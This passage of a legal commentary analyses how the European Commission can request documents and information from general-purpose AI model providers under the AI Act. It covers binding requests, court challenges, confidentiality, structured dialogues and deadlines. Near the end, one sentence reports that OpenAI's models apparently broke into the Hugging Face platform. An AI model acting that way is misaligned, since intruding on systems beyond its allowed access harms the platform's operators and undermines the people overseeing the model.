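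The procedural regulation doesn't resolve this. Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) refers to a "decision" requesting access to a model, and contains nothing similar about information. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that requests for information are not decisions, because Article 92 of the Act doesn't use the word "decision" for access requests. The Commission evidently thinks it can request access by decision even though the Act doesn't say so, and it could presumably do the same for information under Article 91.

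The binding reading fits the wording better, since the two-step reading relies on a distinction that Article 91 doesn't make. But the missing warning would make it hard to fine a provider for leaving a single letter unanswered. The Commission can fix this by sending a second request that contains the warning, which is roughly what Euractiv describes.

On either reading, the Commission can fine a provider for a false or misleading answer, even to a simple request. The readings differ only on whether it can also fine a provider for not answering.

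### Challenging a request in court

The form of a request also determines whether a provider can challenge it. Companies can ask the EU's General Court to annul a Commission act only if the act has binding legal effects, and they normally have two months to do so.

If every Article 91 request is binding, a provider can challenge the first one in court. A provider that wants to contest the request has to do so then, because a court may refuse to hear the complaint later in a case about a fine. On the two-step reading, the provider has nothing to challenge until the Commission adopts a decision. The Commission would have trouble arguing both that a provider has to answer a simple request and that the provider can't challenge it because it has no legal effects.

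A February 2026 ruling may help providers a little. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) held that WhatsApp could challenge a decision of the European Data Protection Board. The General Court had dismissed the case, partly because it saw the decision as only an intermediate step before the Irish regulator's final decision. So an act can be open to challenge even if it comes partway through a procedure. But WhatsApp was challenging a formal decision, and a letter titled "simple request" may not be one.

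Article 94 gives model providers the procedural rights in Article 18 of the EU's market surveillance regulation. Under Article 18, an authority has to state the exact grounds for any "measure, decision or order", explain how to appeal, and normally allow at least ten working days for comments beforehand. If an Article 91 request is a binding order, the provider could argue that it had a right to comment before the request was final. A structured dialogue could give it that opportunity, but the AI Office doesn't have to hold one.

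Going to court is slow and doesn't by itself suspend the request. In the dispute over Meta's internal documents, the Commission adopted the contested decisions in May 2020 and Meta sued in July. Even so, Meta had handed over almost a million documents by August, according to *T-451/20*, a set of slides on the case (Alessi, 2026). The General Court ruled against Meta in May 2023, and an appeal was still before the Court of Justice in 2026. By the end of a case that long, a company that releases several models a year would have long since withdrawn the model in dispute.

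A provider can also wait for a fine and appeal against it. The Court of Justice then has "unlimited jurisdiction", meaning it can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Necessity and reasons

The leading case on vague requests concerns a 94-page questionnaire that the Commission sent to HeidelbergCement in 2011, when it suspected a cement cartel. The questionnaire asked for details of a large number of transactions involving twelve countries over ten years. The Commission explained its suspicions in two short paragraphs, which mentioned import restrictions, market-sharing, price coordination and "other anti-competitive practices" in cement "and related products".

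In *HeidelbergCement v Commission* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union annulled the Commission's whole decision. The Court held that the Commission doesn't have to share all its evidence or give a precise legal analysis, but must clearly indicate the suspicions it is investigating. Otherwise neither the company nor a court can tell whether the information is necessary. The Court also found that the Commission could have been more specific, because it had first inspected cement companies more than two years before the decision and had already sent several requests.

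In Meta's case, the General Court considered when requested information is necessary. The Commission had asked for documents containing certain search terms, and Meta objected that the terms would inevitably pick up many irrelevant documents. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-451/20* (2023), information is necessary if the Commission "could reasonably suppose", when it makes the request, that the information may help it determine whether an infringement has taken place. Information can meet this test even if some of it turns out to be useless.

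Meta had criticised some search terms as examples of a wider problem, but the court refused to assess the request as a whole. It reviewed only the terms that Meta had specifically challenged in its application and presumed the others lawful. A provider that objects to an Article 91 request should therefore object question by question. A general complaint that 80 questions are too many would probably fail, even if ten of them were unjustified.

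Meta appealed on grounds that include the refusal to make an overall assessment, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-496/23 P* (2024). Cyprus Mail's *Meta slams EU's aberrant antitrust demands for data on Facebook* (2025) reported that a Commission lawyer at the November 2025 hearing called requests based on search terms "common practice" among competition authorities worldwide.

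In February 2026, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, who advises the Court, proposed dismissing the appeal. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms* (2026) adds that necessity can't be assessed on numbers alone. The opinion doesn't bind the judges, and the 2023 judgment stands for now. In mid-November 2026, the European Commission's online list of its reactions to judgments included no ruling on the appeal, though the list may not be complete.

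In competition law, the Commission requests information to investigate a suspected infringement, and it has to identify the suspicion. Article 91 of the AI Act has no such requirement, so the analogy is imperfect. To adapt the HeidelbergCement rule, a court might ask the Commission to name the duty it is checking and the model concerned. The Commission could do that fairly easily, so it probably has more freedom under the AI Act than in a cartel case.

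Providers have one argument that Meta didn't, because Article 78(2) of the AI Act requires authorities to request only data that is "strictly necessary" for assessing the risk posed by AI systems and for exercising their powers. That sounds more demanding than "could reasonably suppose". But the requirement is in an article about confidentiality and refers to systems, not models. A court could treat it as a rule against collecting more data than the task requires, and leave the Commission to judge what might be useful.

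### Self-incrimination and legal advice

A company under investigation has a limited right not to incriminate itself. The main case is *Orkem v Commission* (374/87), a 1989 judgment about a suspected plastics cartel. The Court held that the Commission can make a company disclose facts and hand over existing documents, even if they help prove that it broke the law. But the Commission can't force the company to give answers that would amount to admitting the infringement, because the Commission has to prove that itself.

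The AI Office could ask when a provider tested whether its model could help with biological weapons, and what the results were. It couldn't insist on an answer to "Why did you release the model without adequate testing?", because any direct answer would concede that the testing was inadequate.

It is harder to say whether the AI Office may ask why the provider considers the remaining risk acceptable, because a poor answer could be strong evidence of a breach of Article 55. But unlike a suspected cartel member, which has no duty to keep a written justification of its conduct, a provider of a model with systemic risk has to assess its risks and be able to show that it has done so. Asking for that justification is closer to requesting a document than a confession, so *Orkem* probably doesn't prevent it.

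The cement cases left open how much analysis the Commission can demand. HeidelbergCement argued that having to evaluate information for the Commission breached its rights of defence, but the Court annulled the Commission's decision because the reasons given for it were inadequate, and didn't consider the company's other complaints. Wahl (2015), in *Opinion of Advocate General Wahl*, considered self-incrimination in a parallel appeal by the cement company Buzzi Unicem.

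The form of the request also matters because the *Orkem* rule protects companies only from being forced to answer. A provider that was free to ignore a simple request would find it hard to claim that the request had forced an admission out of it. Reading such requests as binding is tougher on providers but gives them more protection on this point.

Legal privilege, which protects a client's communications with its lawyers, is narrower in EU competition law than many American companies would expect. Under *AM&S Europe v Commission* (1982), it covers communications that relate to the client's rights of defence and are with independent lawyers entitled to practise in a member state. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the Court of Justice confirmed that it doesn't cover communications with in-house lawyers.

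For an AI company in California, EU legal professional privilege doesn't cover emails from its own legal department or, on the wording of *AM&S*, those from its American law firm. Some more recent judgments protect legal advice more broadly under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and a provider could try to rely on them. Even then, it couldn't protect test results by copying in a lawyer.

### Trade secrets

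Much of the information the AI Office seeks, such as a frontier model's data mixture or the details of its training, would be valuable to competitors. Article 91 has no exception for trade secrets. Instead, the Act protects them through rules on what the Commission may do with the information after receiving it.

Article 78 requires the Commission, and everyone else who helps to apply the Act, to protect confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code. This suggests that providers cannot withhold such information. Article 53(7) makes the point more explicitly by applying the same protection to documentation obtained under that article, "including trade secrets". Authorities must also protect the data with adequate cybersecurity and delete it when they no longer need it.

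A provider that blacks out its training methods because they are secret has given an incomplete answer. It should send the full version and mark the confidential parts.

The procedural regulation has more detailed rules, but they cover only information the Commission obtains for proceedings it has formally opened with a view to imposing a fine. The Commission can request documentation and information under Article 91 before it opens such proceedings, and Article 78 is then the main protection.

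Once proceedings are open, the Commission can ask a company to identify its business secrets, justify each claim and supply a redacted version. If the company doesn't, the Commission may treat the information as not confidential. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, it must tell the company before disclosing anything, and the company has a week to object. The Commission can then overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must wait at least another week before disclosing the information.

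A provider facing a fine has a right to see the evidence. Under Article 8 of the regulation, it can ask for access to the file after the Commission has sent its preliminary findings. The file may include evidence from other companies. In a case about a fine-tuned model, for example, it might contain technical documentation from the company that built the original model.

The accused provider gets every document mentioned in the findings, with business secrets redacted. The complete, unredacted file normally goes only to a limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whose names the provider has given the Commission in advance. They can't be the provider's employees or pass on what they read. If one of them takes a job with the provider or a competitor within three years of the end of the investigation, the Commission must be told.

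This protects the other company's secrets but makes the defence harder, because the provider's own engineers are often the people best able to spot a mistake in a technical document, and they may never see the document. The outside advisers have one week to request a non-confidential version to show their client, but the Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases. In exceptional cases, the Commission can also withhold a document from the outside advisers.

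Under Article 9(2) of the regulation, a company that voluntarily supplies documents agrees that the Commission may give others access to them under the regulation's rules. If a simple request isn't binding, an answer to it might count as voluntary. The regulation doesn't define "voluntary", so a provider would do well to mark its business secrets even when answering a simple request.

### Staff messages about a release

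Suppose a provider states in its Model Report that the biological risk of its new model is acceptable. The AI Office wants to see what staff said to each other before the release, so it asks for all messages about the biological tests that three named managers sent or received in the preceding month.

The messages are information, and they could show whether the company followed its own criteria or wrote the justification afterwards. The competition cases support such a request. According to Alessi, the Commission first wanted documents from 58 people in Meta's case, then reduced the number to three after months of discussion. The European Commission reports that the General Court has also upheld decisions requiring the media companies Vivendi and Lagardère to hand over internal documents.

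A provider would have to hand over a requested message that reads "we haven't tested this properly", because *Orkem* doesn't protect documents that already exist. It could probably withhold a message asking an outside lawyer in Brussels for advice on a possible investigation.

Some of the messages may be private. In Meta's case, the President of the General Court suspended the contested decision until there was a special procedure for documents unrelated to the business that contained sensitive personal data. The Commission then set up a virtual data room, where a few of its officials could look at those documents with Meta's lawyers present and decide which to put on the file. The AI Act doesn't provide for a data room, but the Commission could include one in a request.

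Work messages on personal phones are more sensitive. In *Imagens Médicas Integradas*, the Court of Justice held that competition authorities can generally seize professional emails during an inspection without a judge's prior approval. If the emails are on a device also used privately, a court or an independent administrative body may have to approve access first. Under Article 91, the company would collect the messages itself, so officials wouldn't search anyone's phone, but the company might have no right to search it either.

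A request for every message containing the word "risk" from every employee would be much harder to defend. The Commission already had leaked documents that made it suspicious of Meta, but it might have nothing comparable in a routine check under the AI Act. A serious incident or a whistleblower's report would strengthen its position.

### An experiment that nobody ran

The AI Office might suspect that a model is better at hacking than its provider thinks, and ask for the model's results on a particular set of 200 tasks. If the provider never ran that test, can the Commission make it do so?

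Article 91 obliges the provider to "supply" information, which suggests information it already has or can compile from what it has. This would include a count of last year's security breaches drawn from internal logs. It may not include the results of a new experiment, which would be facts that nobody knew before. The boundary is uncertain in competition law as well, because HeidelbergCement argued that it had no duty even to prepare and process information for the Commission, and the Court did not rule on that argument.

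The structure of the AI Act suggests that the Commission cannot use Article 91 to order a provider to run experiments. The Commission's powers to evaluate models and order measures, under Articles 92 and 93, are subject to conditions, which it could avoid if Article 91 let it request the results of a new test. To argue that it does have this power, the Commission could cite the words "any additional information" and the provider's own duty under Article 55 to evaluate a model with systemic risk.

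The Commission can certainly ask whether the provider ran the test, what it ran instead and whether anyone proposed it. "We did not run this test" is a complete answer if it is true. It may also be a damaging one, if the model has systemic risk and the test was an obvious one to run. (Article 2(8) separately exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market.)

### A report held by an outside evaluator

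Providers often pay other organisations to test their models. If the provider has a copy of the test report, the Commission can ask for it. A confidentiality agreement with the evaluator shouldn't prevent this, since a private contract doesn't override a legal duty to answer. The report may also contain the evaluator's own secrets, such as test questions that would be useless if they became public. The confidentiality rules protect these too, because they cover the secrets of any person or company.

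The provider's duty is less clear if the evaluator sent it a ten-page summary and kept the full report. The Commission can't send an Article 91 request to the evaluator, and whether the provider has to obtain the report probably depends on their contract. If the contract gives the provider a right to a copy, "we don't have it" would probably not be a full answer. Otherwise, the provider can only ask the evaluator for a copy and tell the AI Office who holds the report.

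A provider that has only a summary of an external evaluation should at least mention that a longer version exists. If the AI Office asked for all external evaluations and received only the summary, without being told it was a summary, the answer would be misleading. Once it knew about the longer version, the AI Office could approach the evaluator informally, and the evaluator could choose to share the report if its contract allowed. A company could still avoid disclosing the details of bad results by arranging never to receive them.

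### Records of a model released before August 2025

The duties do not bind providers of these older models until August 2027, so until then it is debatable whether information about such a model can be "necessary" for assessing compliance.

A provider could reasonably argue that there is no compliance to assess until the deadline. The Commission could reply that the Act requires the provider to take the necessary steps to comply by then. That might justify asking about progress, but it would be a weaker basis for demanding a full Annex XI file, which need not exist yet.

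The Commission has a much better case if it needs the old records to assess a newer model. A provider may have built its 2026 model by training a 2024 model further, or may rely on the older model's test results to argue that the new one is similarly safe. The relevant parts of the old file are evidence about a model for which the provider's duties already apply. The Commission may also need a few facts to establish whether a model is old, such as its release date and how much the provider has changed it since. It should state its purpose in the request, because a provider asked for its 2024 training records without explanation would have good grounds to object.

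## The structured dialogue

Before the Commission requests information from a provider, the AI Office can invite the provider to a "structured dialogue". The Act allows the same step before a request for access to a model, and before a request for measures such as new safeguards or a recall. It contains no definition of the term, so the meaning has to come from these three provisions:

| Provision | What the dialogue comes before | Stated subject |
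|---|---|---|
| Article 91(2) | A request for documentation or information | None |
| Article 92(7) | A request for access to the model | Internal testing, safeguards against systemic risk, and other steps to reduce it |
| Article 93(2) | A request for measures | None, but the provider can offer commitments |

In each provision, the AI Office "may initiate" the dialogue, so the dialogue is optional. A provider can suggest one but has no right to it, and can't object to a request on the ground that no dialogue came first.

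A provider can probably also decline an invitation. Article 101 doesn't list this among the conduct the Commission can fine, although providers have a general duty to cooperate. If a provider declined, the Commission would probably send a formal request.

A dialogue probably cannot replace a request for information. Under Article 92, the AI Office needs to show that the information "gathered pursuant to Article 91" was insufficient before it can evaluate a model for compliance. The Office could argue that an unhelpful dialogue under Article 91(2) meets this condition, but the provider could fairly reply that the Office had not yet asked for anything the provider was obliged to supply. It is therefore safer for the Office to send a request before it begins an evaluation.

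### Ordinary contact and formal hearings

The European Commission's (2025) guidelines for model providers distinguish structured dialogues from everyday contact. They encourage "close informal cooperation" while a provider is training its model, and mention structured dialogues only as an example of how providers should engage at the later stages of "potential formal proceedings". In practice, both might be video calls between the same engineers and officials. The main difference is that an invitation to a structured dialogue affects the time limit for fines.

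The hearing that precedes a fine comes much later than the structured dialogue. Article 101(2) requires the Commission to send the provider its preliminary findings and give it an opportunity to respond. Under the Commission's procedural regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing, with up to 50 pages of argument plus supporting evidence, and can ask for access to the file.

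A provider in a structured dialogue has none of these rights. The Commission may not suspect anything yet, and if it does, the provider may not know what. The Commission therefore can't treat a dialogue as a substitute for the hearing.

### Commitments that the Commission can make binding

A structured dialogue held before a request for measures can end in a settlement. Under Article 93(3), a provider of a model with systemic risk can offer commitments to mitigate a systemic risk at EU level. The Commission can then make those commitments binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action".

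Suppose the AI Office worries that a model is too helpful to hackers. The provider might offer to restrict the model's cyber abilities to verified security firms and to have an outside team test the restriction every three months. If the Commission accepts, the provider must legally do both, and the case ends without a recall or an order.

Only providers of models with systemic risk can use the settlement under Article 93(3). It doesn't cover promises made in a dialogue under Article 91 or 92, so the Commission can't use it to make those promises binding, though they may still matter as evidence of good faith.

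Commitments may also let the Commission obtain mitigation measures it couldn't yet order. It can require such measures only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern, but the European Commission's text of Article 93 sets no such condition for accepting commitments. Since restricting a model requires no evaluation, the AI Office could apparently open a dialogue because it was considering a restriction and obtain a commitment to mitigation measures instead.

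The consequences of breaking a commitment are less clear. The procedural regulation allows the Commission to reopen fining proceedings. Article 101 also provides for fines on a provider that "failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93", but the provider offers a commitment without the Commission requesting it. The Commission could argue that its decision turned the offer into a requested measure, or fine the provider for breaching the underlying duty to mitigate systemic risk. The Commission also takes commitments into account when setting the amount of a fine.

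### The effect on the time limit for fines

The Commission has five years to fine a provider, counted from the day of the conduct or, if it continues, from the day it stops. Under Article 10(3)(c) of the procedural regulation, an invitation to a structured dialogue restarts the five years. The period ends after ten years at the latest, however often it restarts, not counting time when a court is reviewing the Commission's decision.

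The invitation restarts the limitation period for fines even if the provider declines it. Without this rule, a provider could keep the AI Office talking until it was too late to impose a fine. A request for information also restarts the period, so the invitation matters mainly when no request follows a long dialogue.

A conversation may still trigger the restart even if it is called informal. The structured dialogue is only one example on a list, and the general rule covers "any action taken by the Commission for the purpose of its investigation". A letter about a suspected breach might count whatever its title, while general advice on how to complete a form probably wouldn't.

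### What the rules leave open

The procedural regulation mentions structured dialogues only in that list. Neither it nor the Act has rules on:

- whether the provider gets an agenda or questions in advance
- who attends, and whether anyone keeps minutes
- how long a dialogue can last
- whether the public learns that it took place
- whether the Commission can use what the provider says as evidence

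The general confidentiality rules that protect answers to a request also protect what the Commission learns in a structured dialogue. But if documents that a provider volunteers in the dialogue become part of a fining case, the provider is treated as having agreed to let others access them.

Nothing in either regulation prevents the Commission from using a provider's statements against it. The *Orkem* rule on self-incrimination is unlikely to help, since it protects companies from being forced to answer, and speaking in a dialogue is voluntary. The provider might not see the officials' notes, because its right of access to the file excludes the Commission's internal documents. A careful provider would keep its own minutes and send the AI Office a copy.

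### Could the Commission fine a misleading statement?

A provider might tell the AI Office in a structured dialogue that an outside team tested its model for cyber risks before release, when the team actually tested an earlier version. Whether the Commission could fine the provider depends on how one reads Article 101(1)(b). In the European Commission's text, it covers a provider that didn't comply with an Article 91 request "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information".

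The quoted words don't mention a request, so on their own they would cover anything a provider tells the Commission, including in a dialogue or an informal email.

The fine for incomplete or misleading information seems more likely to cover only answers to requests than to extend to the structured dialogue. It appears in a point that otherwise deals with Article 91 requests. A request must also warn the provider about fines for misleading information, and nobody has to give that warning in a dialogue. It is also hard to call information "incomplete" unless someone has specified what they wanted, so a court would probably hesitate to fine a company for leaving something out of a conversation that had no agenda.

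The Commission could still argue that a deliberate lie in a dialogue breaches the duty to cooperate. It could also reopen a fining case that it had closed because of misleading information, and the regulation doesn't limit this power to information from formal answers.

The AI Office can also avoid the problem by putting the important questions from the dialogue into a formal request. The Commission can then fine the provider if it repeats a false statement it made in the dialogue. If the provider corrects the statement instead, the Office has the right information and a reason to check the provider's other statements.

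### Informal cooperation in 2025 and 2026

For the first year, the AI Office could only talk to providers. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission invited providers to contact the Office immediately and told those expecting difficulties to explain how and when they would comply. It also promised particular consideration for companies releasing their first model with systemic risk.

The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes what followed as "technical compliance dialogues", in which the Office asked providers about how they assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission expected these dialogues to continue after August 2026 and, if anything, to intensify.

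Accounts differ on how well this worked. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, calls the approach before August "very cooperative". The AI Office was less satisfied. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*, reports, without giving names, that an official complained in March that larger providers had been hesitant to share information, including the summary of training data that the law already required them to publish. Some smaller providers had been more forthcoming.

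The informal contacts influenced who received a formal request. Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv in August that the Commission didn't send the safety request to every provider because it had already been in very close dialogue with some of them. The copyright requests went to developers that hadn't published the training-data form or hadn't answered informal questions.

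Virkkunen's explanation makes sense if the Commission had already received the answers it needed. But it is unclear from her explanation whether those answers were in writing or covered the same questions as the formal request. If they were only oral, the Commission might know just as much about the companies that didn't receive the request, but it would have weaker evidence and probably no power to fine them for a misleading answer.

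### Has the AI Office held a structured dialogue?

There is no clear public evidence that the Commission has held a structured dialogue. It calls its exchanges "technical compliance dialogues", and neither Virkkunen's remarks to Euractiv nor Mätzler's account of the first requests mentions a structured dialogue. *EU Commission Opens Strategic Dialogue with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Esther, 2026) describes "formal discussions" that the Commission confirmed in May 2026. The power to request information under Article 91 didn't apply until August, so a dialogue in May could hardly have been the formal step before such a request.

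The AI Office could have held structured dialogues in the roughly three weeks between 2 August and the first requests on 24 August, or before the later requests of the autumn. It doesn't have to announce them, so some may have taken place even though there is no public evidence of them. A provider would know from its invitation, and has good reason to keep it because the date determines how long the Commission can still impose a fine.

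### Dialogue or formal demands?

The Commission's main argument for talking first is that technical dialogues help it assess compliance and clarify questions while supporting providers' efforts. For example, an official who wants to know how a company monitors misuse may not know which records exist. After an hour with the company's engineers, the official can ask for two specific reports instead of "all documents relating to monitoring". The request is then easier to answer and to defend in court. Discussion also greatly narrowed the Commission's demands in Meta's competition case.

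Dialogue also saves staff time, which the AI Office is short of. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the Office's AI safety unit has only about 40 people. A dispute that ends in commitments is less likely to occupy them for years in court.

Critics of the AI Office mostly object to its pace, and their criticism is of enforcement in general more than of structured dialogues. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement is "not on the level" he would like, according to Uuk. Brando Benifei, who was one of the Parliament's lead negotiators on the Act, wants the Office to use its powers more actively. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports his complaint that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. (Euractiv has reported that OpenAI did notify the EU of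 the hack under the Act. Both can be true if the notification came after the post.)

The Commission can take urgent action without waiting for a dialogue to finish. Under Article 5(3) of the procedural regulation, it can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law. It can do this before it opens fining proceedings. In less urgent cases, the restarted time limit preserves the Commission's power to fine, but it doesn't protect people from harm by the model in the meantime.

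Others worry that the AI Office relies too much on what companies tell it. In November 2026, the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, sent EU leaders an open letter, which two members of the European Parliament and the computer scientist Stuart Russell supported. According to Uuk's (2026) summary in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the organisations asked the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where necessary. They also asked for the capacity to verify providers' claims about matters such as computation and test results. This is a good reason not to end with a dialogue, but a company's answer to a formal request is also only its own account, and verifying either requires evaluations or other evidence.

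Outsiders can't tell what a company promised in a private meeting, and the Commission didn't name the companies that received its August requests. But a formal request leaves a dated document with a stated purpose, which a court can examine later.

A stronger objection is that the structured dialogue could lead to unequal treatment of providers. Paul Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* notes that the Commission encourages providers to approach the AI Office themselves if they want its collaborative treatment. That favours companies with the staff to do so. According to the guidelines, providers outside the Code of Practice may also receive more requests for information, because the Commission knows less about how they comply. That reason is fair, but two companies with the same gap in their testing could face different legal risks because one talked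 to the Office earlier. The Commission could reduce this problem by asking both for short written answers to the same core questions.

Regular private meetings could also make officials reluctant to confront the companies they depend on for technical knowledge. There is some public evidence against this so far. The Commission was in talks with OpenAI and Anthropic in May, yet the AI Office later sent both companies requests about their safety incidents. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, reports that the office sent the requests after finding the companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient.

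## Deadlines, reasoned requests and defective answers

The Commission decides how long a provider has to answer a formal request. Article 91(4), as the Commission reproduces it, sets no minimum or maximum number of days. The Commission could, for example, give a provider a week to send a file that should already exist and two months to compile a year of test logs.

Article 13 of the European Commission's procedural regulation limits this freedom a little. When setting a deadline, the Commission must consider the relevant facts and law and the interests of everyone concerned, including the right to be heard and the need to investigate promptly. This standard is vague, but a provider can use it to argue against a deadline. For example, if the Commission requests three years of logs within five days, the provider can argue that the Commission ignored how long the work takes.

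Articles 12 and 13 of the procedural regulation presumably cover information requests under Article 91 of the AI Act, because they refer to time limits under the Act in general. But the regulation's first article mentions only model evaluations and fining proceedings, so it isn't clear that the regulation applies to information requests.

### Counting the days

Article 12 borrows its method from the Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971), which governs time limits across EU law. The main rules are:

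- The day of the event that starts the period doesn't count.
- Weekends and public holidays count, unless the period is in working days.
- If the last day is a weekend or public holiday, the period runs to the end of the next working day.
- Any period of two days or more must include at least two working days.

The procedural regulation moves the start of the time limit from the day after the event to the next working day after it. This helps a provider that receives a request on a Friday evening or just before Christmas.

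A holiday can extend the deadline only if it is a holiday in the member state or EU institution where the provider has to act, so a company in San Francisco gets no extra day for Thanksgiving.

Neither regulation specifies when a provider has received an electronic request, so the parties could disagree about the first day of the period. The weekend rule covers only periods, so if the request sets a calendar date instead, the provider seems to be bound by that date under the 1971 regulation even if it is a Sunday. The Commission can avoid both problems by setting a specific working day as the deadline.

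### One request, from receipt to extension

Suppose a provider receives a request on Friday 5 February 2027 for the reports on all twelve cyber tests of a new model, with a deadline of 20 days.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| Friday 5 February | The request arrives. This day doesn't count. |
| Monday 8 February | Day 1 |
| Monday 22 February | Day 15. The provider asks for more time for three reports. |
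| Thursday 25 February | The Commission extends the deadline for those three to 11 March. |
| Saturday 27 February | Day 20 |
| Monday 1 March | Deadline for the other nine reports |
| Thursday 11 March | Extended deadline |

Without the special starting rule, day 1 would have been Saturday 6 February and the deadline Thursday 25 February. The provider gains four days because of two weekends.

To get an extension, the provider has to send a reasoned request before the deadline expires. The Commission then considers whether the reasons are sufficiently substantiated and whether the delay could harm the investigation. In the example, the provider might explain that an outside evaluator holds the three missing reports and has promised them by 9 March, which is a specific reason the Commission can check. A request saying only that the safety team is very busy would probably fail.

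Offering the nine finished reports on time also helps, because the Commission can start reading them and loses less by waiting for the rest.

Asking for more time doesn't suspend the deadline. The regulation sets no time limit for the Commission's reply, so a provider that asks shortly before the deadline may be refused after it has passed. The regulation also doesn't limit the number or length of extensions, or oblige the Commission to grant any.

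### Filing the answer

Article 14 requires providers to send documents digitally, with at least one qualified electronic signature. This signature uses a certificate from an approved supplier, and EU law treats it like a handwritten one. A non-European company without one should arrange it before a request arrives.

The Commission treats a digital document as received on the day it sends an acknowledgment, regardless of when the provider submitted the document. If the provider in the example uploads its last three reports at 6 p.m. on 11 March and an official acknowledges them the next morning, the reports are a day late on a literal reading of this rule.

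If a provider supplies the requested information within the period but the Commission is slow to acknowledge it, a fine for lateness would be hard to defend. But the regulation sets no time limit for that acknowledgement, so it would be sensible to file a few days early.

A document counts as not received at all if:

- it, or part of it, is unusable
- it contains viruses, malware or other threats
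- the Commission can't verify the signature

The malware rule could affect a provider acting in good faith. Evidence from a cyber test may include working attack code that the model wrote, and a virus scanner won't distinguish code sent as evidence from other malware. A provider in this position should agree on a safe way to send the evidence before submitting it.

The Commission must tell the sender about such a problem without undue delay and allow a reasonable time to fix it. The regulation doesn't specify whether the fixed file then counts as on time, though it would be odd to penalise a provider for lateness after giving it time to fix the file.

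Registered mail is allowed only if exceptional circumstances make digital filing impossible or exceedingly difficult, and hand delivery only if registered mail won't work either. Paper documents count as received on the day they are delivered.

### Who has to give reasons to whom

The provider's request for more time is only one of several "reasoned" or "substantiated" requests in these rules. They go in different directions:

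| Who gives the reasons | To whom | What they want | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Commission | A later deadline | Must ask before the deadline expires |
| Scientific panel | AI Office | An Article 91 request to a provider | The Office processes it within two weeks |
| AI Office | Authorised representative | Documents that demonstrate compliance | None in the Act |
| National market surveillance authority | AI Office | Information about a model | The Office supplies it within 30 days |
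| National market surveillance authority | AI Office | Action against an AI system that the Office supervises | The Office replies within four months |
| Provider of a designated model | Commission | A new look at whether the model has systemic risk | None for the reply |

The last of these appears in a recital reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*. Under that recital, the Commission should take the provider's request into account and may reassess the model.

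A downstream provider's complaint to the European Commission differs from all of them because the Commission, not the complainant, decides what to ask the model's provider.

### The scientific panel's route

The scientific panel can't question a provider itself, so it has to persuade the Commission to do so. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) explains how.

Suppose the panel is advising the AI Office on how to test whether models can find security flaws, and its experts want to see how three companies run their own tests. The rapporteur, the expert who leads that piece of work, has to get the approval of at least a third of the panel. With 60 experts, that means 20. The rapporteur then writes to the AI Office and has to show that:

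- without the information, they could not carry out the task
- they are not asking for more information, or more detailed information, than the task requires

The first condition is strict. An expert who could write a decent opinion from published papers might not meet it, even if the companies' logs would allow a better one.

The AI Office has two weeks to process the request once it is complete. The Office can ask the rapporteur for more information any time before it decides, and the request then counts as incomplete until the information arrives, so the process can take longer than two weeks. The Office must take trade secrets into account in its assessment. If it refuses the request, it must give the panel its reasons.

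If the AI Office agrees, it "may prepare a decision" for the Commission to send the request. The word "decision" slightly supports the view that such a request is binding. Only the rapporteur and the contributors, normally two, can read the provider's answer, and only for a limited time. The rapporteur must first promise to use the information only for the stated purpose and describe how they will keep it safe. The Office can still refuse access if it foresees a security risk.

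Twenty experts may have to support a request whose answer only three of them will see. Limiting access this way protects the companies but makes it harder for the rest of the panel to check the conclusions.

The Commission also has a lot of control over the route. It appoints the rapporteurs, after consulting the panel's chair, and only a rapporteur can make the request. Panel members can start work on their own initiative, but the regulation doesn't set out how they would get the provider's information if the Commission hadn't appointed a rapporteur for that work.

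If the panel suspects danger, it can also send the AI Office a qualified alert, which needs a simple majority, or 31 of 60 members. The Office then has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information, evaluate the model or take other measures. An alert needs more votes, but it doesn't depend on a rapporteur, and the Office can do more in response than request information.

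### Representatives and national authorities

The AI Office must give reasons when it asks a provider's authorised representative for documents. However, under Article 54, as presented in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, it can ask for a copy of the representative's mandate without giving reasons.

Article 54 doesn't specify what the reasons for a request must contain. A letter identifying the model, the duty the Office is checking and the documents it wants would probably be enough. With a deadline and the warning about fines, the same letter could also serve as an Article 91 request. The Office has good reason to combine the two requests, because the specific fine for not answering applies only to requests under Article 91. If the representative ignored a request made only under Article 54, the Commission would have to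 argue that the provider had breached the Act in some other way.

National authorities may be unable to get the information they need about the model behind a system they are investigating. Suppose the Spanish authority is investigating a program that ranks job applicants, and suspects that it disadvantages older people. The program runs on another company's model, and that company won't explain how it filtered its training data.

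Under the European Commission's *Article 75*, the authority can send the AI Office a reasoned request if, despite making "all appropriate efforts", it can't get the information about the underlying model that it needs to finish investigating a high-risk system. The Office must then supply whatever information it considers relevant without delay, and within 30 days at the latest. The July 2026 amendments rewrote much of Article 75 but did not change the paragraph on these requests.

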